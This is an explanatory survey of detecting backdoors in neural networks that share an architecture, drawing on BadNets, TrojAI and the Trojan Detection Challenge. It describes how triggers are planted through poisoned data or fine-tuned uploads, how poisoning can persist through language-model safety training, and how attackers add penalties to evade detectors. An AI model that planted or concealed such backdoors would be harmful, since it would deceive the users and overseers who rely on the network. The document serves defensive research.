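# Detecting and removing backdoors in neural networks that share an architecture

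## What a backdoor is and what the defender is given

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is behaviour planted in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. A defender has two tasks. Detection is deciding whether a finished network has a backdoor, and repair is removing the backdoor without ruining the network for ordinary use. For both tasks, a defender who has many networks with the same architecture (the same layout of layers and units) can compare them with one another as well as test each one by itself.

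The usual example is a traffic-sign classifier. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs to the training data, each with a yellow square on the sign and the label "speed limit sign". Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had already built such a network in *BadNets* (2017). They started from 8,612 images of US road signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning), pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs, and changed the labels of those copies to "speed limit". Ordinary training then adjusted the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make its answers match the labels as closely as possible. Only the square distinguishes the mislabelled stop signs from the ordinary ones, so the weights come to depend on it.

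The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, compared with 90.0% for a network that Gu and colleagues trained on clean data, so testing it on ordinary photographs would probably not have revealed the backdoor. But it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

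Retraining did not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. When the Swedish network was made from a clean US network instead, the trigger lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points.

### The basic measures

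The target is the class or text that the attacker wants the network to output, here "speed limit". Two numbers describe how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without a trigger. If the network classifies 900 of 1,000 ordinary signs correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the network outputs the target. If it labels 180 of 200 stop signs with a yellow square "speed limit", the ASR is 90%.

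Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, leave images of the target class out of the ASR because correct classifications of them would count as successful attacks. Suppose the tester also pastes the square onto 100 real speed-limit signs. A network with no backdoor will correctly classify those 100 as speed limits and score 100 out of 300, an ASR of 33%.

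AUC measures how well a detector separates backdoored networks from clean ones. The detector gives each network a suspicion score, and AUC is the probability that a random backdoored network scores higher than a random clean one. If two backdoored networks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are four pairs of one backdoored and one clean network. The detector orders every pair correctly except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

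AUC measures only ranking. TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors that started in 2020, first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which also requires well-calibrated probabilities and heavily penalises confident mistakes. According to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities to suit the metric, and the organisers eventually switched to AUC. The switch was sensible for comparing methods, but somebody with a single downloaded network has nothing to rank it against and still needs a threshold above which to reject it.

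### The defender's position

Gu and colleagues describe two ways a user can end up with a network that someone else trained. She may outsource the training, sending a description of the architecture to a contractor who returns the weights, or she may download a trained network from a public repository and adapt it to her own task. In either case she can measure clean accuracy on her own data. The attacker knows she will do this and has kept clean accuracy high.

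The defender has the weights and can run the network on any input. She may also have a few clean inputs. In TrojAI's first round, which *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) summarises, each network sorted images into five classes and came with 100 clean images per class. The defender does not have the training data or any example of the trigger, and she does not know the target or whether the network has a backdoor.

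Guo and colleagues separate defences that inspect the network itself from those that screen the training data for poisoned examples and those that check each input at run time. Screening is of little use to a buyer who never sees the data. Even developers who do see it may be unable to screen it, since the *TrojAI* page of IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that funded the programme, describes today's vast public datasets as impractical to secure or monitor. Filtering at run time protects a network already in service, but the defender considered here must decide before deployment whether to trust a set of weights, or must repair them. Attackers can also build a backdoor into the architecture, but Reese and colleagues set such attacks aside because a buyer can check the network's definition against the published design.

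Even a defender who has the weights has trouble deciding what counts as a backdoor. Reese and colleagues point out that a network which consistently misclassifies one kind of input may have a backdoor or may be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to make a clean network misclassify, make the distinction harder, because a small patch that changes a clean network's output looks much like a trigger. TrojAI's test team therefore tried to build networks that were accurate and fairly robust to adversarial examples. Detectors still raised false alarms throughout the programme, and the competing teams had to write filters to remove them.

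Backdoors have become a more practical threat as more people build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a popular model from a site such as Hugging Face, fine-tunes it (trains it further) to add a backdoor, and uploads it under a similar name. They also cite research in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data had effects that persisted through later safety training for three of four attack goals. So far, researchers have mostly shown that such attacks are possible. The TrojAI teams found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when they ran their detectors on models from public repositories. This is mildly reassuring, but the detectors may have missed some backdoors, and Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved case.

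### What models can share

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines two networks as sharing an architecture if they have the same types of layers, connected in the same way, and the same number of weight arrays with the same sizes. The paper allows a few mismatched arrays, such as the final layers of two classifiers with different sets of classes, and leaves them out of the comparison.

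When networks share only an architecture, and each started from its own random weights, the defender can still compare corresponding layers. For example, she can check whether the weights in the fifth layer of one network are unusually large. But she can't sensibly compare individual weights by position, because the order of hidden units within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. Training from random weights is as likely to produce one order as another, so the hundredth unit in one network has no particular relation to the hundredth unit in the next. Huster and colleagues found that a detector that compares weights position by position can do little better than guessing on such networks unless it first removes the effect of this ordering.

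This changes when every network began as a copy of one trained network, the base model, and then received further training. The units started in the same order, and Reese and colleagues found that the weights moved fairly little in TrojAI's fine-tuned networks. The defender can subtract the base model's weights from those of a suspect network and examine only what the later training changed. The difference excludes everything the two networks share, which is most of what the suspect network has learned, but it must contain any backdoor added during fine-tuning. It would also exclude a backdoor already present in the base model. Reese and colleagues say that a single source model made detection significantly easier for methods that analyse weights.

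The networks may also share a training recipe, meaning the same data source, training settings and procedure for planting backdoors, with only the random seed, trigger and target varying. This largely removes ordinary sources of variation, such as different data or learning rates, so a systematic difference between the clean and backdoored networks is likely to come from the backdoors or from how they were planted. A defender with enough labelled examples can then train a meta-classifier, which takes whole networks as inputs and labels each one clean or backdoored. This kind of sharing is the least likely outside a laboratory, because an attacker has no reason to follow the recipe behind the defender's examples. A meta-classifier that has learned features specific to one recipe may miss a backdoor made with another.

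### Model sets and how they test a defence

Researchers make their own networks so that they know which ones have backdoors. A model set is a collection of clean and backdoored networks produced by one procedure. The two largest efforts to build model sets as public tests are TrojAI and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

TrojAI ran as a series of rounds, each with its own task and kinds of trigger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The test team made 19,264 networks, about half of them backdoored, ranging from tiny networks for security tasks to language models with 9 billion parameters. In early image rounds, the triggers were coloured polygons on synthetic road signs and colour filters over the whole picture. Some triggers worked only on one class of object or only in one part of the image. The team also pasted the same polygon onto objects of other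 classes and kept their correct labels, so that a network had to learn the exact condition. In language rounds, the trigger was a word or a short phrase.

For a typical detection round, the organisers divided the networks into training, test and holdout models. They published the training models with their labels but kept the test models on their own machines. Roughly every 12 hours, a team could submit a detector as a sealed software package that ran without an internet connection and returned only results and logs. Under this sequestered evaluation, teams cannot look at the test models, adjust the detector by hand or work out the answers themselves. Repeated submissions still leak information, because a team can keep any change that raises its score. The organisers therefore ran detectors on the holdout models to see how far a team had fitted its method to the test set. According to *Scanning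 Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), all three groups are now available for download, so a recent paper that reports results on TrojAI models has not necessarily passed a sequestered test.

The number of labelled examples per architecture matters as much as the total. TrojAI's first round had 1,000 training models in three architectures, and its second had 1,104 in 22, or about 50 for each. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* listing for September 2022 gives 288 image classifiers, half of them backdoored; Huster and colleagues count three architectures in that round. Later rounds provided even fewer models, because the organisers wanted detectors that worked without a large reference collection. In some rounds a team received one clean and one backdoored example.

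| Model set | Models with labels, for development | Models withheld for scoring | How training began |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 200 | Random weights |
| TrojAI, image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 432 | Standard pretrained models |
| TrojAI, question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | Standard pretrained models |
| TrojAI, large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | Pretrained language models |
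| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022, detection track | 1,000 (250 per task) | 2,000 | Random weights for the clean networks |

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, was a much more uniform test. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, report training 3,000 networks for its detection track, divided equally among training, validation and test sets and among four image tasks. Each task therefore had 250 labelled training networks, half of them backdoored. Each task also used one architecture: a small convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST), Wide Residual Networks for two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and a Vision Transformer for German traffic signs (GTSRB). Triggers were random patches or faint patterns over the whole image, and each backdoored network had one randomly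 chosen target.

The organisers designed these backdoors to be hard to find. They produced each backdoored network by fine-tuning a clean one, with a penalty for differing from clean networks, and trained it to ignore patterns that only resembled its trigger. Huster and colleagues, however, write that all the challenge's networks started from random weights. The two accounts can both be true if each clean network started from its own random weights, in which case the set as a whole had no common base model.

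The rules, on the challenge's *Tracks* page, allowed five submissions a day on the validation set but only five in total on the test set, and barred contestants from training extra networks to enlarge the collection. For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new MNIST networks with an attack that another contestant had designed to evade detection, and released no training models for it. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's announcement, *Final Round Dataset*, they wanted to see how detectors built on one distribution of networks would perform when the distribution shifted.

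## Finding backdoors by comparing the weights of many models

A defender can train a meta-classifier on networks labelled clean or backdoored. She computes the same list of numbers, called features, from each network's weights, and the meta-classifier learns to predict the labels from these features. To check a new network, she computes its features and the meta-classifier returns a score. She doesn't have to run any inputs through the new network, so she needs no data from its task and no theory of what the trigger looks like. Scoring is also fast. Reese and colleagues report that one such detector processed all the networks in TrojAI's first malware round in about ten minutes.

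The hard part is choosing the features. An image classifier can have tens of millions of weights, while the later TrojAI rounds supplied a few hundred labelled networks at most. A detector trained on every weight would have far more inputs than examples and could fit the labels using chance patterns in the weights.

### Summary statistics and singular values

One remedy is to replace each layer's weights with a short summary. The TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) recorded each layer's smallest and largest weights, mean, median and standard deviation, along with measures of how lopsided and heavy-tailed its weights were and several norms, which measure the weights' overall size. The team could also compute these statistics for each channel, a slice of a convolutional layer's weights. Channel statistics can expose a change that affects only a few channels,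 but there are many more of them than layer statistics.

The overall size of a network's weights did not distinguish backdoored from clean networks among the image classifiers from September 2022 (TrojAI's round 11). Backdoored networks might be expected to have larger weights, because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. But when Huster and colleagues compared the networks' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), the two groups overlapped so heavily that a threshold was right only half the time. They then gave the norm of each weight array separately to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees that vote, and it labelled 64% of unseen networks correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about backdoors, in the pattern across layers rather than the overall size. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong explanation of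 why these features work.

Singular values can distinguish weight matrices that have the same average. They measure how much a layer's weight matrix stretches its input in different directions. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) both have an average weight of 1. The first has singular values 3 and 1, while the second has 2 and 0 because it maps inputs along one direction to zero. A backdoor that ties one pattern to one response might add a direction in which the matrix stretches its input strongly. Convolutional weights come in four-dimensional arrays, which the defender must first reshape into matrices. She has to reshape every network's weights in the same way, because different ways of reshaping give different singular values.

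The ICSI team passed its features to standard classifiers such as gradient-boosted trees, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and random forests. Across rounds 12 to 18, the AUC was 0.95 or higher in five of the seven rounds. It was 0.99 on two of the three malware rounds but 0.72 on the third, round 18, so good results on one set of networks do not guarantee good results on another set trained for a similar task. The detector still ranked the round 18 networks better than chance, but it was confidently wrong about some of them. Its cross-entropy was therefore 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

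### The final-layer test

A defender can reason about where a backdoor should show up in the weights, instead of letting a classifier learn which statistics matter. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) did this for a network's final layer in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*. The final layer has one row of weights for each class. To compute a class's score, the network multiplies each of its internal features by the matching weight in that class's row and adds up the results.

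During training, an example labelled with a class adds a positive multiple of its features to that class's row and subtracts multiples of them from the other rows. Suppose an image has features (2, 0, 1), the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The update to the class's row is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) × (2, 0, 1), or (0.18, 0, 0.09), which raises the row's sum by 0.27. In most image classifiers the features come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so this step can't lower the sum.

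In a clean network, only pictures of speed-limit signs add positive amounts to the "speed limit" row. If the attacker pastes a yellow square on signs of every class and labels them all "speed limit", pictures from every class add positive amounts to that row, because most of the original sign is still visible and produces its usual features. The target class's row should therefore end up with an unusually large sum.

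Dixon's Q test is a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest value and the next largest by the sample's range. Suppose a network has eight classes with row sums of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0. Then Q is (4.0 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 1.0), or 0.67. For eight values, the cut-off at 90% confidence is 0.468, so the defender would conclude that the network probably has a backdoor and that the last class is its target. If the largest sum were 2.3, Q would be 0.3 / 1.3, or 0.23, and the defender would not flag the network. Fields and colleagues use row averages instead of sums, which gives the same Q because every row has the same number of weights.

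The test works on a single network, but a defender can improve it by using other networks, labelled as clean or backdoored, to set the cut-off. This helps because row sums naturally vary more in some architectures than in others. Fields and colleagues examined 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI networks. With a cut-off of 0.38, the test missed 2% of the networks whose trigger was a coloured polygon and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. They chose the cut-off using results on the same networks, so these error rates are probably somewhat too low. For triggers that recolour the whole image, they report a miss rate of 2% in the text but 16.3% in the accompanying table, both at a false-alarm rate of 9%.

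Fields and colleagues tested an age classifier in which the attack had raised the target's row average and lowered the others, as their argument predicts. But the target's row had started unusually low, so it didn't become a high outlier and the test missed it. The rise was visible only in comparison with a clean network of the same architecture. Fields and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows about the test can add a penalty during training that keeps the target's row average down.

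Later evidence is much less favourable. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tried the final-layer test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, covering a dozen architectures and a wider range of attacks. Even with a new cut-off for each combination of architecture and dataset, the test found only 64% of the backdoored networks and flagged 11% of the clean ones. It worked perfectly on one architecture trained on German traffic signs. On handwritten digits, it flagged 45% of the clean networks but only 15% of the backdoored ones.

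Yu and colleagues explain why the row sum is unreliable. The score for a class also includes a bias, a constant added for every input. In some backdoored networks, the bias for the target class had risen while its row of weights looked ordinary. In others, only some of the weights in the row had changed. The original argument correctly describes one way that training can produce a backdoor, but there are others.

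### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues gave a classifier individual weights instead of summaries of them. They asked whether clean and backdoored networks are linearly separable, meaning that comparing a weighted sum of a network's weights with a threshold is enough to tell them apart. They trained a separate classifier for each architecture.

The first step was to flatten each network by writing all its weight arrays, or tensors, as one long list in a fixed order. Each position in the list then refers to the same connection in every network.

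If the networks were fine-tuned from a common base model, the method subtracts the base model's weights and analyses the changes. Subtraction alone doesn't help a linear classifier, because it shifts every network by the same amount and leaves their relative positions unchanged. It helps when combined with normalisation, which divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the base model, 0.501 in a clean network and 0.504 in a backdoored one. Suppose also that the tensor's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, while the changes from fine-tuning have a standard deviation of only 0.002. Normalising the weights themselves gives 5.01 and 5.04, a gap of 0.03. Normalising the changes gives 0.5 and 2.0, a gap of 1.5. A 1% difference between the two networks' standard deviations would shift one of the normalised weights by about 0.05, which is more than the 0.03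 gap.

Next, they chose the most informative tensors by training a small classifier on each tensor separately, testing it on networks held back from training, and keeping the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC. This step prevents large tensors from crowding out small ones. For example, 64 weights in a normalisation layer may be more informative than 20 million in a language model's table of word embeddings.

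Within those tensors, they computed the AUC of each weight used alone as the suspicion score and kept the 1,000 weights whose AUC was furthest from 0.5. An AUC of 0.05 is as useful as 0.95 because it means that low values of the weight are associated with backdoors.

This ranking is risky when there are few labelled networks. With ten clean and ten backdoored networks, a weight that has nothing to do with backdoors has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the two groups perfectly. Among 20 million such weights, more than 200 would do so by luck.

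Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the 1,000 chosen weights. This model multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds the results and a constant to get a total s, and converts s into a probability of a backdoor with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A penalty on large coefficients limits overfitting. To set the penalty's strength, the researchers repeatedly held out a random tenth of the training networks and picked the value that gave the best probabilities on the held-out networks.

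The table shows AUC on TrojAI's test networks for the ICSI team's weight statistics and for the basic version of linear weight classification. The last column gives the best competing result that Huster and colleagues found on the programme's public leaderboard. A dash means the sources give no result.

| TrojAI round | Task | Weight statistics | Linear weight classification | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
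| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

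Linear weight classification did about as well as the best competitors on four of the six rounds, even though Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round and the competitors generally tailored theirs. Its performance dropped sharply on round 13, where the test networks came from a different distribution than the training networks. Its probabilities were also less reliable than its rankings. On round 16, its AUC was 0.89, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, no better than always answering "50%".

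Huster and colleagues also removed steps to see which ones mattered. When they didn't subtract the base model, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 on round 15. It didn't change on the two reinforcement-learning rounds, where the networks had started from random weights, so there was no common base to subtract. When they didn't select tensors, the AUC fell to 0.91 on round 15 and from 0.89 to 0.82 on round 16.

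The method generally needed about 50 labelled networks per architecture. Round 9 had 210 training networks, but they covered three language tasks with three architectures each. That left about 23 networks for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the organisers released the round's test networks, three times as many, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set, which gave each classifier roughly 90 networks. On the holdout networks, all nine classifiers then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. The extra examples helped, but these scores suggest that having too few examples was not the only problem.

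A high score from any of these classifiers is also weak evidence on its own, because it gives the defender a probability but no trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen large numbers of networks quickly, then trying to reconstruct a trigger in the ones it flags.

### Why the order of units matters

The order of hidden units is arbitrary, which makes it unreliable to compare networks' weights by position. For example, a small network might have one input, x, and two hidden units, A and B. Unit A computes 2x and unit B computes −x, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is five times A plus three times B. If we list the weights into the hidden units and then the weights out of them, the flattened network is (2, −1, 5, 3).

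Listing unit B before unit A changes the flattened network to (−1, 2, 3, 5), which differs from the original at every position but computes the same function. When x is 1, both versions give 10, and when x is −2, both give 6. A detector that compares the lists position by position would wrongly treat them as two different networks. Averaging the two lists also fails to preserve the function, because each position holds weights from different units. The average, (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), gives 4 when x is 1 and 0 when x is −2.

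This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with n hidden units has n! (n factorial) possible orders, which is 6 for three units and 3,628,800 for ten. Each layer can be reordered independently, so the counts multiply. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each has about 13 trillion equivalent arrangements.

Networks that use ReLUs also have a scale symmetry. Doubling the weight into a unit and halving the weight out of it does not change the output, so (4, −1, 2.5, 3) is another version of the small network above. *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification* (2026) describes both permutation and scale symmetries as obstacles for ordinary classifiers that take weights as input.

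Networks fine-tuned from the same base model largely avoid the ordering problem. If two networks both start at (2, −1, 5, 3), fine-tuning might change one to (2.1, −0.9, 4.9, 3.1) and the other to (1.9, −1.1, 5.0, 2.8). The first position still refers to unit A in both. For the units to swap places, the first weight would have to change from about 2 to about −1 and the second from about −1 to about 2, and fine-tuning rarely changes weights that much. The match is less reliable in parts that the developer replaced before fine-tuning, such as a new final layer.

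Networks trained from different random weights have no such common starting point, but linear weight classification can still work on them. Without any correction for order, it had an AUC of 1.00 on two such sets of networks, those of round 14 and the CIFAR-100 networks of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. Huster and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps some backdoors shift most of the weights in a layer in the same direction, which would be detectable whatever the order of the weights.

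### Sorting the weights

A simple way to remove the effect of order is to sort the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest. The lists (2, −1) and (−1, 2) both become (−1, 2). In a sorted tensor of 1,000 weights, position 990 always contains the eleventh-largest weight, whichever unit it belongs to. The classifier can then learn, for example, that the largest weights in a certain layer are larger in backdoored networks. Sorting keeps every value but loses the information about which connection it came from.

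Huster and colleagues compared the method with and without sorting on the challenge's networks and on round 11's fine-tuned networks. For the challenge, they held out a tenth of the labelled networks at a time and averaged the results.

| Networks | Starting point | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
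| ResNet, small photographs (CIFAR-100) | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, traffic signs (GTSRB) | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | Pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | Pretrained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | Pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting the weights made the method work on three of the four challenge tasks but made it worse on all three architectures in round 11. Huster and colleagues think that the fine-tuned networks represent concepts in much the same places, so sorting destroys useful information. This fits the small example above. If one particular weight is consistently slightly higher in backdoored networks, a classifier trained on unsorted weights can use that difference directly. After sorting, the same change moves one value slightly along a list of thousands, which is very hard to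 detect.

But the size of the loss is uncertain. In the same paper's leaderboard results, the sorted version has an AUC of 0.99 on all of round 11, which is hard to reconcile with 0.80 and 0.81 on two of the round's three architectures. Huster and colleagues don't explain the difference. The gain on networks with random starts is better supported, because they found it again on a separate set of 400 clothing classifiers that they trained themselves. With sorting, 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on both architectures in that set.

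The clothing classifiers had two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark, so the researchers could also train a detector on one and test it on the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00, depending on the architecture and which trigger they trained the detector on. Without sorting, it was between 0.45 and 0.63. The sorted weights must therefore reflect something that the two kinds of backdoor have in common. But the researchers planted both with the same training procedure, so the result is only weak evidence about backdoors that another attacker might make.

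They also tried more elaborate corrections, including matching up the units of different networks before comparing them, but none reliably did better than sorting.

### Classifiers that ignore order

Another solution is to build a classifier that gives the same answer for every order of the units, so it doesn't have to learn that the order is irrelevant. The TrojAI team led by SRI International, a research institute, worked out the form such a classifier must take. Reese and colleagues explain the argument with a function of three inputs, x₀, x₁ and x₂.

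We can approximate a smooth function by adding a constant, a multiple of each input, and a multiple of each product of two inputs. With three inputs, this takes 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the single inputs, and nine for the products, counting x₀x₁ and x₁x₀ separately.

Now require the function to give the same answer whenever we reorder the inputs. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must give the same result however we scale them, which is possible only if x₀ and x₁ have the same coefficient. The same reasoning applies to x₂, so the three coefficients for the single inputs reduce to one. The three squares must also share a coefficient, and so must the six products of different inputs. Only four coefficients are left:

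f = a + b(x₀ + x₁ + x₂) + c(x₀² + x₁² + x₂²) + d(x₀ + x₁ + x₂)²

The requirement reduces the number of coefficients in a function of this kind with N inputs from N² + N + 1, which is more than a million when N is 1,000, to four for any N. The classifier can then compute the function from two sums. Having fewer coefficients also means that the classifier can be fitted with fewer labelled networks, which helps because the defender has few of them.

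The formula also shows why linear weight classification needed sorting. A linear function has only the terms a and b, and if it must ignore the order of its inputs, it can use only their total. Sorting avoids this limit because it is a nonlinear step applied before the linear classifier.

A weight matrix is more complicated than a list of three numbers because its rows and columns can change order independently. The SRI team therefore used sums of products of matrix entries. Reordering the matrix's rows and columns either leaves these sums unchanged or reorders them in the same way. The team alternated these sums with ordinary network layers to make a classifier that could learn complex features.

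The results varied by round. For most rounds, the team gave the classifier histograms of each layer's weights and eigenvalues (numbers closely related to singular values) and also made it ignore the order of the layers. This version had an AUC of 0.98 on a reinforcement-learning round but only 0.68 on round 11, where linear weight classification had 0.99. On the malware classifiers of round 12, it had 0.67. Replacing the histograms with the raw weights raised the AUC on round 12 to 0.80, so features learned from the weights worked better there than the histograms. But the raw-weight version was practical only for small networks, since even ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights were too much for a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

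Reese and colleagues wanted a detector that could transfer to new architectures, but they suggest that ignoring the order of the layers was too strong an assumption. A defender whose networks all share one architecture gains nothing by ignoring this order, because the fifth layer of one network corresponds to the fifth layer of every other.

Researchers outside backdoor detection have continued to develop classifiers of this type, for example to identify the image that a small network encodes. In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) prove that all the prominent designs built to respect permutation symmetry can represent the same set of functions, and that they can approximate any suitable function under mild conditions on the weights. This suggests that a defender choosing between them should care mainly about how much memory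 they use and how well they learn from few examples. *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts* reports that versions based on graphs and transformers typically scale poorly to wider networks, a practical limit that the SRI team also encountered.

*What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes an alternative that avoids much of the problem by passing chosen inputs through a weight matrix and classifying the network from the responses. The method uses only the layer that gives the best results by itself, much as Huster and colleagues discarded most tensors before training their classifier.

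### Detection from clean networks only

All the classifiers so far need backdoored networks to train on, but a defender may have only clean ones. In that case, she can compute the mean and standard deviation of each feature across clean networks with the same architecture, and then measure how many standard deviations the suspect network is from the mean. If the norm of a certain layer averages 12 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a network with a norm of 14 is four standard deviations away. To combine many features, she can fit a joint distribution that accounts for correlations, so that she doesn't count the same deviation several times.

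The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't need examples of particular attacks. But it flags anything unusual, and a clean network trained with a different learning rate may look more unusual than a backdoored network trained in the standard way. Estimating the correlations among hundreds of features also requires many clean networks.

DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues built after finding the row-sum test unreliable, comes close to this idea. For each class, it computes up to 62 measurements from the final layer, including the average weight, the bias, the length of the class's row of weights and the angle between that row and the others. It averages these into one score per class, so a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes has a profile of 43 numbers. It then compares this profile with the average profile of clean networks and flags the network if the two point in sufficiently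 different directions. The networks must have the same classes as well as the same architecture.

On the 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks on which the row-sum test had failed, DFBScanner found 97% of the backdoors and flagged 1% of the clean networks. On the researchers' full set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, it again found 97% of the backdoors and flagged 4% of the clean networks. Yu and colleagues chose the measurements and the threshold using 864 backdoored networks and 160 clean ones, so these results don't show how well the method would work if only clean networks were available for that step. When they repeated the step with only half of the attacks, the results were nearly as good, so DFBScanner does not seem to need an example of every attack.

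Yu and colleagues also tested the detector on mixed groups of networks, as if a defender had downloaded a batch and suspected that a few were backdoored. Instead of using a clean average, they compared each network with all the others in its group and flagged the outliers. With three backdoored networks in each group, the detector found 51 of 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean ones. This is encouraging for a defender who has many networks with the same architecture and no labels. The method relies on most of the group being clean, though, and the clean networks in the test all came from the same laboratory and had the same training settings. The test also replaced only the clean average and the threshold; the measurements still came from the team's earlier work with backdoored examples.

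A detector can wrongly flag clean networks when they vary more than expected. In the same comparison, BARBIE, a 2025 detector that sets boundaries for how clean networks should score, found 88% of the backdoored networks but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues think the likely reason is that the clean networks had started from different random seeds, which made the boundaries unreliable.

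### Loss of signal in larger networks

Weight analysis seems to get harder as networks grow. When the ICSI team held the dataset and trigger type fixed, its detector became less accurate on larger models. Reese and colleagues attribute this to spare capacity. A small network needs most of its weights for its main task, so a backdoor requires large changes to a few of them, whereas a large network can spread the same effect over many small changes.

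Spreading a backdoor across more weights can make it harder to detect because each weight changes less. Suppose a backdoor must add 10 to the target's score and acts through features that all have a value of 1. If the change is spread evenly, each weight must rise by 1 when there are ten weights, but by only 0.01 when there are 1,000. If weights normally vary by about 0.1 between clean networks, the change to each weight is ten times the normal variation in the first case and a tenth of it in the second. A classifier can combine evidence from many weights, but it needs enough labelled networks to learn which weights to combine.

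Huster and colleagues found something similar among the language models in round 9. Their detector did worst on question answering, one of three tasks, and within that task it did better on two simpler architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on the more complex RoBERTa. They suggest that defenders could make backdoors easier to detect by avoiding networks with much more capacity than a task requires. They haven't tested this, and it would be hard to apply to large language models, because their owners want one network to do many things.

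The effect of size is hard to separate from other causes. A larger network gives the classifier more features, so the classifier needs more examples, and its accuracy might fall even if the backdoor were just as visible. Reese and colleagues note that architecture may also matter, with backdoors easier to see in ResNets than in VGG networks, an older design. DFBScanner's results don't simply follow size either. On CIFAR-10, it found all the backdoors in an 18-layer ResNet, 80% in a 16-layer VGG network and only 66% in a small network with six convolutional layers. Yu and colleagues attribute the two lower figures to those networks ending in several fully connected layers, which spreads the change among them and leaves less of it in the last one.

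## Finding backdoors from answers to chosen inputs

A meta-classifier can also classify a network by its outputs. The defender runs the same few inputs through every network and trains the meta-classifier on the outputs instead of the weights. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its outputs, so she doesn't have to sort or match the units. She also doesn't need the suspect network's weights, which helps when a company sells access to a network but keeps the weights private.

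The inputs are hard to choose because the defender doesn't know the trigger and few other inputs would expose a backdoor. In 2019, two groups published much the same solution, learning the inputs along with the classifier.

### Meta Neural Trojan Detection

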